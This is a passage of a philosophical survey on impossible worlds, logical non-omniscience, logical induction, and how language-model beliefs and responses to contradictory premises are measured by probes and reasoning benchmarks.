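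De Finetti proved that credences avoid a guaranteed loss, relative to a given set of worlds, exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values at those worlds (1 for true, 0 for false). At possible worlds, O and not-O have the values 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, and no weighted average of these pairs gives 0.6 and 0.6. At i both values are 1, so if we include i, we can get the clerk's credences by giving each of the possible pairs a weight of 0.4 and i a weight of 0.2. The loss is then no longer guaranteed, because at i both bets would pay and the clerk would gain $8.20.

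A parallel argument uses accuracy. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth values, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.50 whether or not the bridge is open, while credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 0.52. At i, the 0.6 credences are more accurate, with a total error of 0.32 compared with 0.50.

The world i could never be actual, so a clerk who makes these bets will lose money every time. Whether the clerk is also irrational depends on which worlds we count.

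### Worlds a person has not ruled out

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops an answer that Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. A world is personally possible for someone at a given time if they have not ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. On this view, a person is irrational if their credences guarantee a loss at every world that is personally possible for them. A loss at every logically possible world does not by itself make them irrational, because they may not be in a position to see it.

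Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Someone who has not noticed this may have any credences in the three, since all eight combinations of truth values are personally possible. Once they notice, four combinations remain, and their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of those two credences. If they then learn that A and B cannot both be true, their credence in C must equal the sum.

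This treats the clerk's two files differently. Anyone who reads O and not-O and understands "not" has presumably ruled out i, so a credence of 0.6 in both is irrational. A clerk who has not worked through the file about the wind may still rationally have a credence of 0.9 in every entry.

Pettigrew also gives a rule for updating credences. We choose weights that reproduce the old credences, discard the worlds that the person has ruled out, and scale up the remaining weights until they sum to 1. If the clerk starts with the table and discards i, the credences in O, not-O and L all become 0.5, and M rises slightly to 0.125. If the clerk starts instead with the three worlds from Elliott's recipe and learns that exactly one of O and not-O is true, no weight remains to scale up, so the rule yields no new credences. The result of updating therefore depends on the weights, which the clerk's old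 credences may not determine.

Skipper and Bjerring, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, object that on Hacking's view, no incoherence is so obvious that a rational person must notice it. Pettigrew replies using a theorem of I. J. Good, that someone making a decision can expect to do at least as well by first acquiring free information. Reasoning takes effort, but a person who doesn't reason is open to criticism if the expected benefit outweighs that effort. Comparing two adjacent entries takes almost no effort. The reply has a weakness, because the expected benefit depends on the person's own credences. A clerk who is almost certain that the file is in order expects to gain very little from checking it.

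### Logical induction

A bookmaker could exploit the clerk who trusts the file about the wind by selling $10 bets on the four entries at $8.90 each. The clerk would pay $35.60 and get back at most $30. But the bookmaker has to notice the contradiction first, and some contradictions would take too long for anyone to find. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Eells with observing that a bookmaker can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only an omniscient reasoner could avoid every such loss. They propose protecting the reasoner only from bookmakers with limited computing power.

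Their criterion, set out in full in the 2016 paper, treats credences as prices:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of sentences, such as the theorems of arithmetic that it has proved by day n.
- On each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.
- A trader buys and sells shares at these prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
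- We value the trader's holdings on day n at every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the sentences published so far true.

A trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process.

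Suppose a reasoner prices O and not-O at $0.60 each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, gaining $0.20 without risk. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this every day for unlimited gains, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. If the prices stay like this for a thousand days and then become coherent, the trader gains only $200, which the criterion allows. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is incoherent every day, because it assigns nonzero probability to only finitely many sentences and so leaves infinitely many tautologies with probability 0.

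The incoherence disappears in the limit. The price of each sentence must converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If the published theory is consistent, the limiting prices obey all the laws of probability. Theorems get a price of 1, contradictions get 0, and a consequence never gets less than its premise.

A guarantee only about prices in the limit would be weak, because a reasoner could meet it while pricing two incompatible claims about a program's output at $1 each until the program finished running. Logical inductors also learn patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input at once. The claim that it does so on input n is easy to write down but may take far longer than n days to prove. The price of that claim on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Similarly,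 if the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches $0.10.

Open worlds can represent any of these credences but do not explain how a reasoner should form or improve them. Logical induction does, and it also uses something like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. A truth assignment that gets a distant digit of pi wrong still counts towards the value of a trader's holdings until the deductive process rules it out. But these assignments always respect "and", "or" and "not", so i is never among them.

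The guarantees give no useful bound on when they take effect, and the criterion does not constrain the clerk's credences on any particular afternoon. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. The 2017 paper also says it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibles. The agent choosing between two bills would need such beliefs.

### When the premises are inconsistent

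Garrabrant and colleagues assume a consistent theory when they prove that the limiting prices are coherent. Suppose instead that the deductive process publishes the bridge file on the first day. No assignment that respects "not" makes both O and not-O true, so there is no world in which to value a trader's holdings. The set of values is empty, so it trivially has an upper limit, and no trader counts as exploiting the prices. A reasoner who always prices M and not-M at $1 each therefore meets the criterion. An empty set of worlds makes the clerk believe everything in the standard model, but here it puts no constraint on the clerk's degrees of belief.

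The criterion becomes empty as soon as the process publishes all four entries about the wind, even if nobody has derived L, because no assignment that respects the connectives makes them all true. It is also empty if a contradiction emerges only after a long proof in arithmetic, because traders have finitely many days before then and their gains on those days are finite.

The process could publish "the file contains O" instead of O, as the careful clerk would. The prices of O and not-O would then sum to $1 in the limit, and the conflict would have no special effect on M. But if the process never settles whether the bridge is open, the theorems guarantee only that the limiting price of O is strictly between $0 and $1, so the clerk can't use them to decide which entry to trust.

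Alternatively, we could value the holdings at four-valued worlds, where O and not-O can both be true. De Finetti's theorem holds for any set of worlds. Pettigrew reports that Robbie Williams has applied Hacking's idea to people who are unsure which logic is correct. For logical induction, someone would have to prove the main theorems again. With four-valued worlds, M could be false at some of the worlds that count, so a reasoner could no longer price both M and not-M at $1 forever. But unless the arrow had its own clause, L could also be false at some of them, and the file would give the clerk no more reason to raise the price of L than the price of M.

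## Belief in a language model

We stipulated the clerk's beliefs and then looked for worlds to fit them. With a language model, we first have to find out what it believes, if it believes anything. Some open world makes true exactly the sentences to which the model answers "yes", and we can make that world the only one accessible to the model. But we could do the same for the sentences in a dictionary, so finding a world that fits doesn't show that the model has beliefs. The worlds describe beliefs only if the model's answers stay the same when we reword the questions, and if the sentences it accepts help to explain what it does.

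A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text. They usually then fine-tune it, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

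"What the model believes" could mean the answers it gives, something its activations represent, or the conclusions it reaches when it reasons at length. These can differ.

### Belief as assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credences by its answers. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed". We then do the same for the replies that dissent. The credence in p is:

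> probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

A model's credence in a proposition is the probability that it assents, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. This leaves out replies that do neither, such as refusals. Suppose we ask whether the bridge is open, and the model gives probability 0.54 to assent, 0.06 to dissent and 0.40 to all other replies. Its credence that the bridge is open is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9.

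The definition allows incoherent credences. "Is the bridge open?" and "Is the bridge not open?" are different prompts, so a model could have a credence of 0.6 in both O and not-O, as the clerk did. Hofweber and colleagues think the definition should allow this, because coherence is a requirement on rational believers and not part of what credence is.

They call what the formula measures "revealed belief", and accept that the formula will not work for a model that can lie. We need evidence of a model's beliefs besides its answers to say that it answered contrary to them.

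### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for evidence of belief in a model's activations. We can often learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. We can, however, read and alter every number inside it. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program trained to predict from a model's activations whether the sentence the model has just processed is true.

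A successful probe may still have found something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what we read from the representation is mostly true, on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, extends to compound sentences, and stays the same when we rephrase a sentence.
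- **Uniformity:** we can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or anything else.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe could instead detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and those beliefs are also roughly coherent.

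Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation of truth by changing its activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted activations from the side that seemed to represent truth to the side that seemed to represent falsehood, and checked whether the model then got more true-or-false questions wrong. They also found that the direction representing truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against the model representing truth the same way across statements.

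These conditions allow some impossible worlds, since a model could represent both O and not-O as true and still be coherent enough overall to count as having beliefs. But they do not fit open worlds in general. Defenders of open worlds allow a believer to accept a sentence and miss any of its equivalents, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein count frequent failures of this kind as evidence that we have not found a belief at all. Their standard suits measurement, where we need to know that the instrument is working. However, when a probe fails on a rephrased sentence, the probe may be faulty or the model may have a real gap in its beliefs, and we cannot tell which from the condition alone.

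### Whether a model ought to be coherent

A language model that asserts both O and not-O could be either irrational or arational, in Hofweber and colleagues' terms. It is irrational if norms of rationality apply to it and it falls short of them, like a person with contradictory beliefs, and arational if no such norms apply to it, like a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the difference between believing and imagining. If I am not a head chef, my belief that I am one is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that I am one. Pre-training adjusts a model's internal states only to predict text, so a false picture of the world that predicted the text more efficiently would not be defective. They conclude that merely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs, even if their activations represent the world. We should not demand that such a model be consistent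 either, since the text it learns from is not.

Fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth a standard for a model's internal states, because developers then select those states partly for leading to true answers. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so consistency becomes a standard too. This standard also extends to degrees of belief, given the argument that coherent credences are more accurate.

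Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference from what training rewards to what the trained model does. A model might track the truth as a means of predicting text, just as people at least sometimes track the truth although evolution selected them for reproducing. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that a means of predicting text is still not a belief, however accurate it is. So the two sides disagree about whether belief depends only on the role a state plays or also on its purpose. Hintikka's clause needs only the role, since it defines belief by which scenarios the agent has ruled out, but the purpose matters when we want to call a contradiction the model's mistake.

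A single impossible world may not be the right way to represent what a pre-trained model believes. Suppose the model continues one document with "the bridge is open" and another with "the bridge is not open". A separate possible world for each document describes this better, as it would for a library whose books contradict each other.

Even where the norms apply, inconsistent answers are hard to interpret, because the model may have faithfully learned inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose testing for this by training models from scratch on text whose consistency is controlled. They report that in a 2024 study of this kind, led by Peter Hase, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text. They take this result largely as a sign that the norms are effective, but we would also expect it from a model that had only learned its text.

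### Easy steps and long proofs

If a language model writes many lines of reasoning before it answers, it can reach conclusions that are missing from its immediate answers. Soysal counts only quick computations as part of belief, while Bjerring and Skipper treat what an agent has yet to infer as a matter of ability. On either view, we want to know how far a model's conclusions go beyond the premises it accepts.

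*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs that a program can check line by line. The formulas have no subject matter, so a model cannot rely on remembered facts. One task is to derive a goal from premises in small steps. When minor syntax errors were ignored, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 72 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.2 on 53 per cent and GPT-4o on 1 per cent. No model reached 40 per cent on the hardest type of problem, although every goal followed from its premises. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the scores matter less than the kinds of failure.

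Language models can fail on long chains of easy steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took 50 proofs of between 323 and 946 lines, hid parts of them, and asked models to fill in the gaps. They left enough visible to make steady progress by hand on the proofs they tried themselves. GPT-5.4 completed 38 per cent of the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 6 per cent. Rare errors can produce low scores like these. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 99.75 per cent, independently of the others, will complete only about 37 per cent of 400-step proofs. An agent that draws every easy inference must believe all the distant consequences of its beliefs, but a very small error rate is enough to avoid this.

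The checker also reports the first line that contains a real mistake. Jago argued that it is never determinate which easy consequence an agent has missed. That may still be true of a model's beliefs, since another attempt at the same proof could fail at a different line, but the location of the first mistake in a particular written proof is determinate.

Another failure is that models often write a step that does not follow, then reject the same step when shown it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures how well a model's outputs on related tasks agree, for instance by comparing the inferences in its proofs with its separate judgements of their validity. They found high instability even in the best models, including on tasks where those models scored well.

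A model's verdict on a step in a long proof can contradict its answer to a short question about that step. We could describe the model with an open world where the step is both valid and not valid. Fragments seem to fit better, because the two verdicts appear in different situations, as Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street did. But Lewis corrected himself once his fragments came together, whereas some models reverse their verdict partway through a single answer, even though they have access to everything they have written.

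Developers can also insert a new belief by fine-tuning a model to assert it or by editing the model's parameters. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the model does not adopt such a belief in response to evidence. But if norms of coherence apply to the model, they apply to its resulting state regardless of how that state arose.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in O and 0.9 in O→L, read as "not-O or L". The worlds where O is true and L is false then have a weight of 0.1, and the worlds where both are true have a weight of 0.4. If the model becomes certain of O, the rules of probability require it to raise its credence in L to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. An edit that makes the model assert O may leave its credence in L unchanged. In Hase's study, methods for updating models fell far short of this ideal. This finding is about the methods, and a model that does not immediately assert L after an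 edit might still derive it when it reasons at length.

### Impossible events and contradictions

When we model someone's beliefs with impossible worlds, we decide which worlds are impossible. The believer may or may not treat these worlds differently from possible worlds that aren't actual. Several studies bear on whether language models do, though most compare impossible events with improbable ones.

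In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with four kinds of ending. One phrase described chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the ending, so less probable endings score higher. In all five neural models they tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, average surprisal rose from each category to the next. The differences remained after they adjusted for how common the endings were. A simpler model, which predicts words by counting sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, did not separate the four categories.

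*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. It compares pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". The first is odd but possible. The second is impossible, but brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do. On pairs like this, in both English and Mandarin, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, which is no better than chance. In one family of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training brought performance above chance.

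The results are compatible because Michaelov and colleagues deliberately set the relatedness of words against the possibility of events, while Hu and colleagues did not. The probability of a sentence reflects everything that makes people likely to write it, including which words tend to occur together. It can therefore track possibility in ordinary cases but mislead us when relatedness and possibility conflict.

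Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used activations instead. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories they tested. It also worked on pairs where the related word was the one that made no sense, some of which came from the same collection as Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences.

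Lepori and colleagues then used these directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table compares their predictions for Gemma 2 9B with predictions from the same model's sentence probabilities:

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
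| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

So the larger models seem to represent something about possibility that is obscured by the probabilities they assign to sentences. But cooling a drink with fire breaks a law of physics, not a law of logic, so a world where it happens is still logically possible, which is the sense of possibility that matters for explosion. Inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, are harder to classify because it is unclear what their happening would even mean.

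*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to logical impossibility. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and asked it to label each as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model chose the expected label 55.3 per cent of the time. It labelled 58 of the statements paradoxical, including half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

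The activations were more informative. At its best layer, a probe distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Lee tested each probe on cases it had not seen in any wording, and classifiers that used only the statements' words or only their length scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The model therefore seems to detect that a statement has a fault more readily than it identifies the fault.

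This does not show that the model represents contradiction differently from falsehood. Lee's comparison statements were coherent, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle", and none was included as a plain falsehood like "Paris is in Spain". To separate contradiction from falsehood, we would need true statements, coherent falsehoods and contradictions on the same subjects, and a direction that picks out the contradictions but not the falsehoods. None of these four studies makes that comparison. Lee also does not claim that the model has a single concept of impossibility, or that what the probe detects causes the model's answers.

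### Asking a model to verify and to refute

We can also build the worlds from a model's answers. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, extend a system they introduced in 2025. A separate program does the logical reasoning and consults a language model only about atomic sentences. For each one, it asks the model to verify the sentence and, in a separate prompt, to refute it. The two replies together give one of the four values that Belnap proposed for a computer with conflicting sources:

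| Asked to verify | Asked to refute | Value | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified | cannot refute | true only | 23% |
| cannot verify | refuted | false only | 36% |
| verified | refuted | both | 31% |
| cannot verify | cannot refute | neither | 11% |

The shares are averages for three models, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 claims drawn from a set of short factual questions. Half of the claims were true. Each reply can also be undefined, if the model fails to give a usable answer, so nine pairs are possible, but only these four occurred in the tests.

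The values of the atomic sentences make up a single four-valued world, from which the reasoner works out the values of compound sentences. If the model both verifies and refutes O, then O and not-O are both true at that world, and M keeps whatever value the model's replies about the museum gave it. Allen and colleagues tested this on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which the reasoner inferred another 712. It found 92 sentences with the value "both", and these contradictions did not spread to the rest of the collection. Many of the 92 were medical errors, such as the inference that an opioid is not addictive, which the model could refute.

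Allen and colleagues also compared the paired questions with a single question asking whether each claim is true. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The paired questions scored 0.74 and the single question 0.66. But the paired method gave a verdict on only 58 per cent of the claims, abstaining on those with the value "both" or "neither", while the single question covered all of them. Much of the gain may come from leaving out the difficult claims. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip the claims it was least sure about too.

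It is also unclear whether "both" always indicates a contradictory belief. In one version of the test, GPT models gave "both" to 59 per cent of claims and "neither" to almost none, while Claude models gave "both" to about 20 per cent and "neither" to about 30 per cent. Allen and colleagues take "both" to reflect real inconsistency in what a model has learned. Some of these results could instead come from models following instructions, since they are told to support a claim in one prompt and to give grounds against it in the other. Comparing the replies with answers to Hofweber and colleagues' neutral yes-or-no question would help to distinguish these explanations.

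The system comes with a proof that its reasoning is sound and complete. The reasoner uses a version of a paraconsistent logic called analytic containment. Soundness means that if the reasoner derives a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion is true under every assignment of values that a language model could supply and that makes the premises true. Completeness means that if a conclusion is true under all those assignments, the reasoner can derive it. The proof has three parts:

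1. The system stores the model's first verdict on each atomic sentence and never asks again. The stored verdicts are a table of values, which is just what an ordinary interpretation of the logic is.
2. Conversely, we can turn any ordinary interpretation into one of these tables by filling in the stored verdicts in advance.
3. The two kinds of interpretation therefore make the same arguments valid, and the logician Thomas Ferguson had already proved soundness and completeness for the ordinary kind.

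The second part does not use a language model. The theorem would hold even if the verdicts came from coin tosses, and Allen and colleagues state that it does not concern the quality of the verdicts. It also does not imply that the model would give the same verdict twice, because storing the first verdict hides any different one the model might give later. The proof also assumes that the prompts express the atomic sentences faithfully.

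The theorem does not imply that the language model accepts what the reasoner derives. If the model verifies O and verifies W, the reasoner will conclude "O and W", but the model might reject that sentence if we asked. We would have to test separately whether the model's own beliefs have the same closure as the reasoner's conclusions.

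## Language models given contradictory premises or impossible hypotheticals

Allen and colleagues used an outside reasoner to stop a model's contradictions from spreading, but most people simply put their documents into a prompt and ask a question. Suppose we give a language model the bridge file, together with the two entries about the ferry (the ferry is running, and the depot has staff whenever the ferry runs). The model could respond in four ways:

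- Explosion: it infers anything at all, including that the museum is shut.
- Following one line: it reasons from some entries as if the conflicting ones were not there.
- Reporting the conflict: it points out the contradiction and stops.
- Drawing the surviving conclusions: it keeps whatever the contradiction does not affect.

| Response | May lorries cross (L)? | Is the museum shut (M)? | Does the depot have staff? |
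|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | yes | yes | yes |
| Following one line, from O | yes | unknown | yes |
| Reporting the conflict | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Drawing the surviving conclusions | depends on the account | unknown | yes |

One question is therefore not enough to tell them apart. A model might answer "yes" about the lorries because it reasons by explosion, because it never noticed not-O, or because it accepts whatever follows from at least one maximal consistent subset of the premises. The museum question directly tests for explosion. The depot question tests whether a model that has noticed the conflict can still reason despite it.

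### A contradiction in the middle of a chain

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Their benchmark, from November 2026, includes problems with these premises:

- X₀ is true.
- If X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on up to X₅.
- X₂ is false.

The real problems use random strings as names and add at least one irrelevant rule. The model is asked whether X₅ is True, False or Indeterminate, and Islam and colleagues count Indeterminate as correct. They denied X₂ instead of X₅ so that a model could not find the conflict just by comparing the question with the premises. As in the file about the wind, the model has to apply modus ponens twice to reach a sentence whose negation is also a premise.

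The table compares results on these problems with results on consistent 128-step chains. Instruction-tuned models answer directly, while reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Type | Consistent chains | Contradictory premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of up to 12 billion parameters | instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | instruction-tuned | 100% | 0.3% |
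| Gemma 3 27B | instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | reasoning | 100% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | reasoning | 85% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | reasoning | 70% | 72.5% |

The instruction-tuned models usually answered True. They could follow 128 rules without a mistake, so they were able to derive X₂ and notice that a premise denied it, but they followed only one line of reasoning. However, Islam and colleagues limited these models to 128 tokens of output and allowed the reasoning models at least 6,000, so the difference between the groups may come as much from having room to work before answering as from training.

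The order of the premises also affected the models' answers, although it doesn't change what follows from them. The distilled Llama model gave the expected answer 90 per cent of the time when the contradicting premise came last and 55 per cent when it came first. DeepSeek-R1 14B did better when the contradicting premise came first. In most cases each model was tested on only 40 contradictory problems, so the margins of error are wide (57 to 84 per cent for gpt-oss).

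### Training a model to stop

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, call this tendency to carry on reasoning despite a contradiction "logic inertia". In their main example, Anne is green or blue, and a series of rules implies that she is cold, rough, young and nice. They then add the fact that Anne is not cold or not nice, and count "false" as the correct answer to every question. On problems of this kind, two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 4B, gave the expected answer to 56.0 and 43.9 per cent of questions respectively.

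When GPT-4o answered incorrectly given A→B, A and not-B, it often pointed out the inconsistency but still concluded B, because A is true and A implies B. Detecting a contradiction is therefore a separate ability from taking it into account when drawing a conclusion.

Bao and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to check the premises first and stop if they conflict. After training, both models were 100 per cent accurate on contradictory problems they had not seen. One stage of the training penalised a model for changing its output when the rules were reworded without changing their logic. This stage cut the smaller model's accuracy on contradictory problems from 100 to 34 per cent, apparently because it also discouraged the model from changing its output when a contradiction required it. A final stage rewarded agreement with a program that computes the expected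 answers, which restored the model's accuracy.

All these problems come from a single template, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles contradictions in ordinary documents. A smaller model with the same training identified 89.4 per cent of the contradictions in a set of everyday English sentence pairs, but that test measures only whether a model can detect a conflict, not what it concludes from one. A model that has learned to stop would also be of limited use to the clerk, who still needs to know whether the depot has staff.

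### The direct test of explosion

The questions in these worked examples concern claims that the premises lead to. *LogicInference* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2022) includes questions about unrelated claims. In one problem, the premises are that everyone is an electrician and that Joseph is not an electrician, and the question is whether we can infer that Joseph is not making tea. The expected answer is "Yes, the premises are contradictory, so we can infer anything from them." In a similar problem, the premises are consistent and concern the weather and Joseph's mood, and the question is whether we can infer that Karen is not an electrician. The expected answer is no.

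This is the right comparison, but Ontañón and colleagues report accuracy only by type of task, with no separate score for contradictory premises. Only 168 of the 4,814 underlying problems in one version of the dataset contained contradictions, so a model could fail on all of them and still do well overall. The models were also small T5 models, with at most 783 million parameters, trained on this dataset. A high score would have shown that such a model can learn to state the rule of explosion, but not that a model accepts arbitrary conclusions without being taught to.

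Bao and colleagues may have collected some relevant evidence. In a sample of 42 questions about contradictory premises, 30 were about claims that do not follow by ordinary chaining. If a model accepted such claims more often after the contradiction was added, that would suggest explosion, but Bao and colleagues' overall scores do not separate these questions from the rest.

A better test would ask both whether the museum is shut and whether it is open, once with the full bridge file and once without not-O. Under explosion, adding not-O would make the model accept that the museum is both shut and open. The wording also matters, because the correct answer to "Does M follow in classical logic?" is yes, whereas "Is the museum shut?" is a question about the museum. A model that knows classical logic could answer yes to the first question and still have no view on the second.

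Explosion can even help a model find contradictions. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to use Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 would find a contradiction in the bridge file whether we added M or not-M, as would other provers that search for contradictions. When both checks find a contradiction, the trained model treats this as a sign that the premises may conflict, and checks the premises alone.

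In one published transcript, assumptions the model had added about rabbits and turtles caused the contradiction. The model identified these assumptions as unsupported by the premises and correctly answered "uncertain". An untrained version of the model made similar assumptions and answered "false". The transcripts are individual examples, so they do not show how often the method works.

### Three right answers to one question

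If we applied each benchmark's scoring to the bridge file, the expected answers would be:

| Scoring | May lorries cross? | Is the museum shut? | Does the depot have staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontañón and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Islam and colleagues | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Bao and colleagues | false | false | false |

The same responses could therefore score low on one of these benchmarks and high on another. None of the benchmarks rewards a model for inferring that the depot has staff without also inferring that the museum is shut. Once a model has detected the contradiction, it can get full marks without using the question.

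Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they chose Indeterminate as the benchmark's answer for conflicting premises, and that the prompt never instructs models to use it in that case. The prompt does describe the model as a "flawless logical reasoning engine". In classical logic, the premises entail both X₅ and its negation, so the instruction-tuned models that answered True made no invalid inference. True is also correct if a conclusion only has to follow from at least one maximal consistent subset of the premises. The more cautious rule, which requires it to follow from every such subset, gives Indeterminate. The score therefore depends on both whether a model notices the conflict and whether it then prefers the cautious rule.

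Plain four-valued worlds, with the arrow read as "not-A or B", would also give Indeterminate for the contradictory problems. But modus ponens fails at these worlds, so they would give Indeterminate for the consistent chains too. A perfect score on the contradictory problems alone therefore doesn't show that a language model can reason from consistent premises.

Bao and colleagues label a claim "false" if a reasoner may not derive it, and they allow no derivations from contradictory premises. So when the premises contradict each other, they label both "the museum is shut" and "the museum is not shut" false. They also checked some of their problems with Lean, a proof checker that uses classical logic. In the sample with contradictory premises, Lean accepted proofs of all 12 claims that follow by ordinary chaining, though the main benchmark labels those claims false.

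Giving models separate labels removes some of this ambiguity. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) told models to answer "inconsistent" if no assignment of truth values fits all the statements, and "underdetermined" if the question has more than one possible answer. The statements refer to each other in a circle. In one example, statement A is "B is true", statement B is "C is false", and statement C is "B is true but A is not". This sounds paradoxical but has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false.

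Four open models from 2024 and 2025 answered "inconsistent" for 64 per cent of the circular problems that have no solution and for 43 per cent of those that have one. When Bae removed the circularity from the solvable problems, the rate fell from 43 to 16 per cent. Rewriting the unsolvable problems as plain constraints, without mentioning truth, cut the correct "inconsistent" answers from 64 to 16 per cent. The models were responding largely to circular wording rather than to inconsistency.

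Any score for reporting contradictions therefore needs to come with a false-alarm rate, which measures how often a model reports a contradiction when the premises are consistent. The reasoning models Islam and colleagues tested look better on this measure, because most of them correctly answered True on nearly all the consistent chains.

### Conflicts between general rules

A clerk's file might contain generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "the bridge is open in the mornings" and "the bridge is shut in high winds". On a windy morning, these support opposite conclusions about whether the bridge is open. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) reports tests of 28 models from 2024 or earlier on problems of this kind. In the best-known example, Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, and Republicans are not pacifists.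 Models are expected to draw no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Claude models got more than 80 per cent of such problems right, while versions of GPT-4 ranged from below 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

These premises can all be true, since Nixon may be an exception to one of the generalisations, so no impossible world is needed to represent them. But Kirkpatrick and Sterken also replaced the generalisations with universal claims, which made the premises contradictory. For example, if all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety does not fly, does it deductively follow that Tweety flies?

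In classical logic, the conclusion still follows when the premise that Tweety does not fly is added, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken count "yes" as correct. On average, the models answered "yes" only 7 per cent of the time with that premise, compared with 75 per cent without it. Adding a contradictory premise made them withdraw a conclusion they would otherwise have drawn, which is the opposite of explosion.

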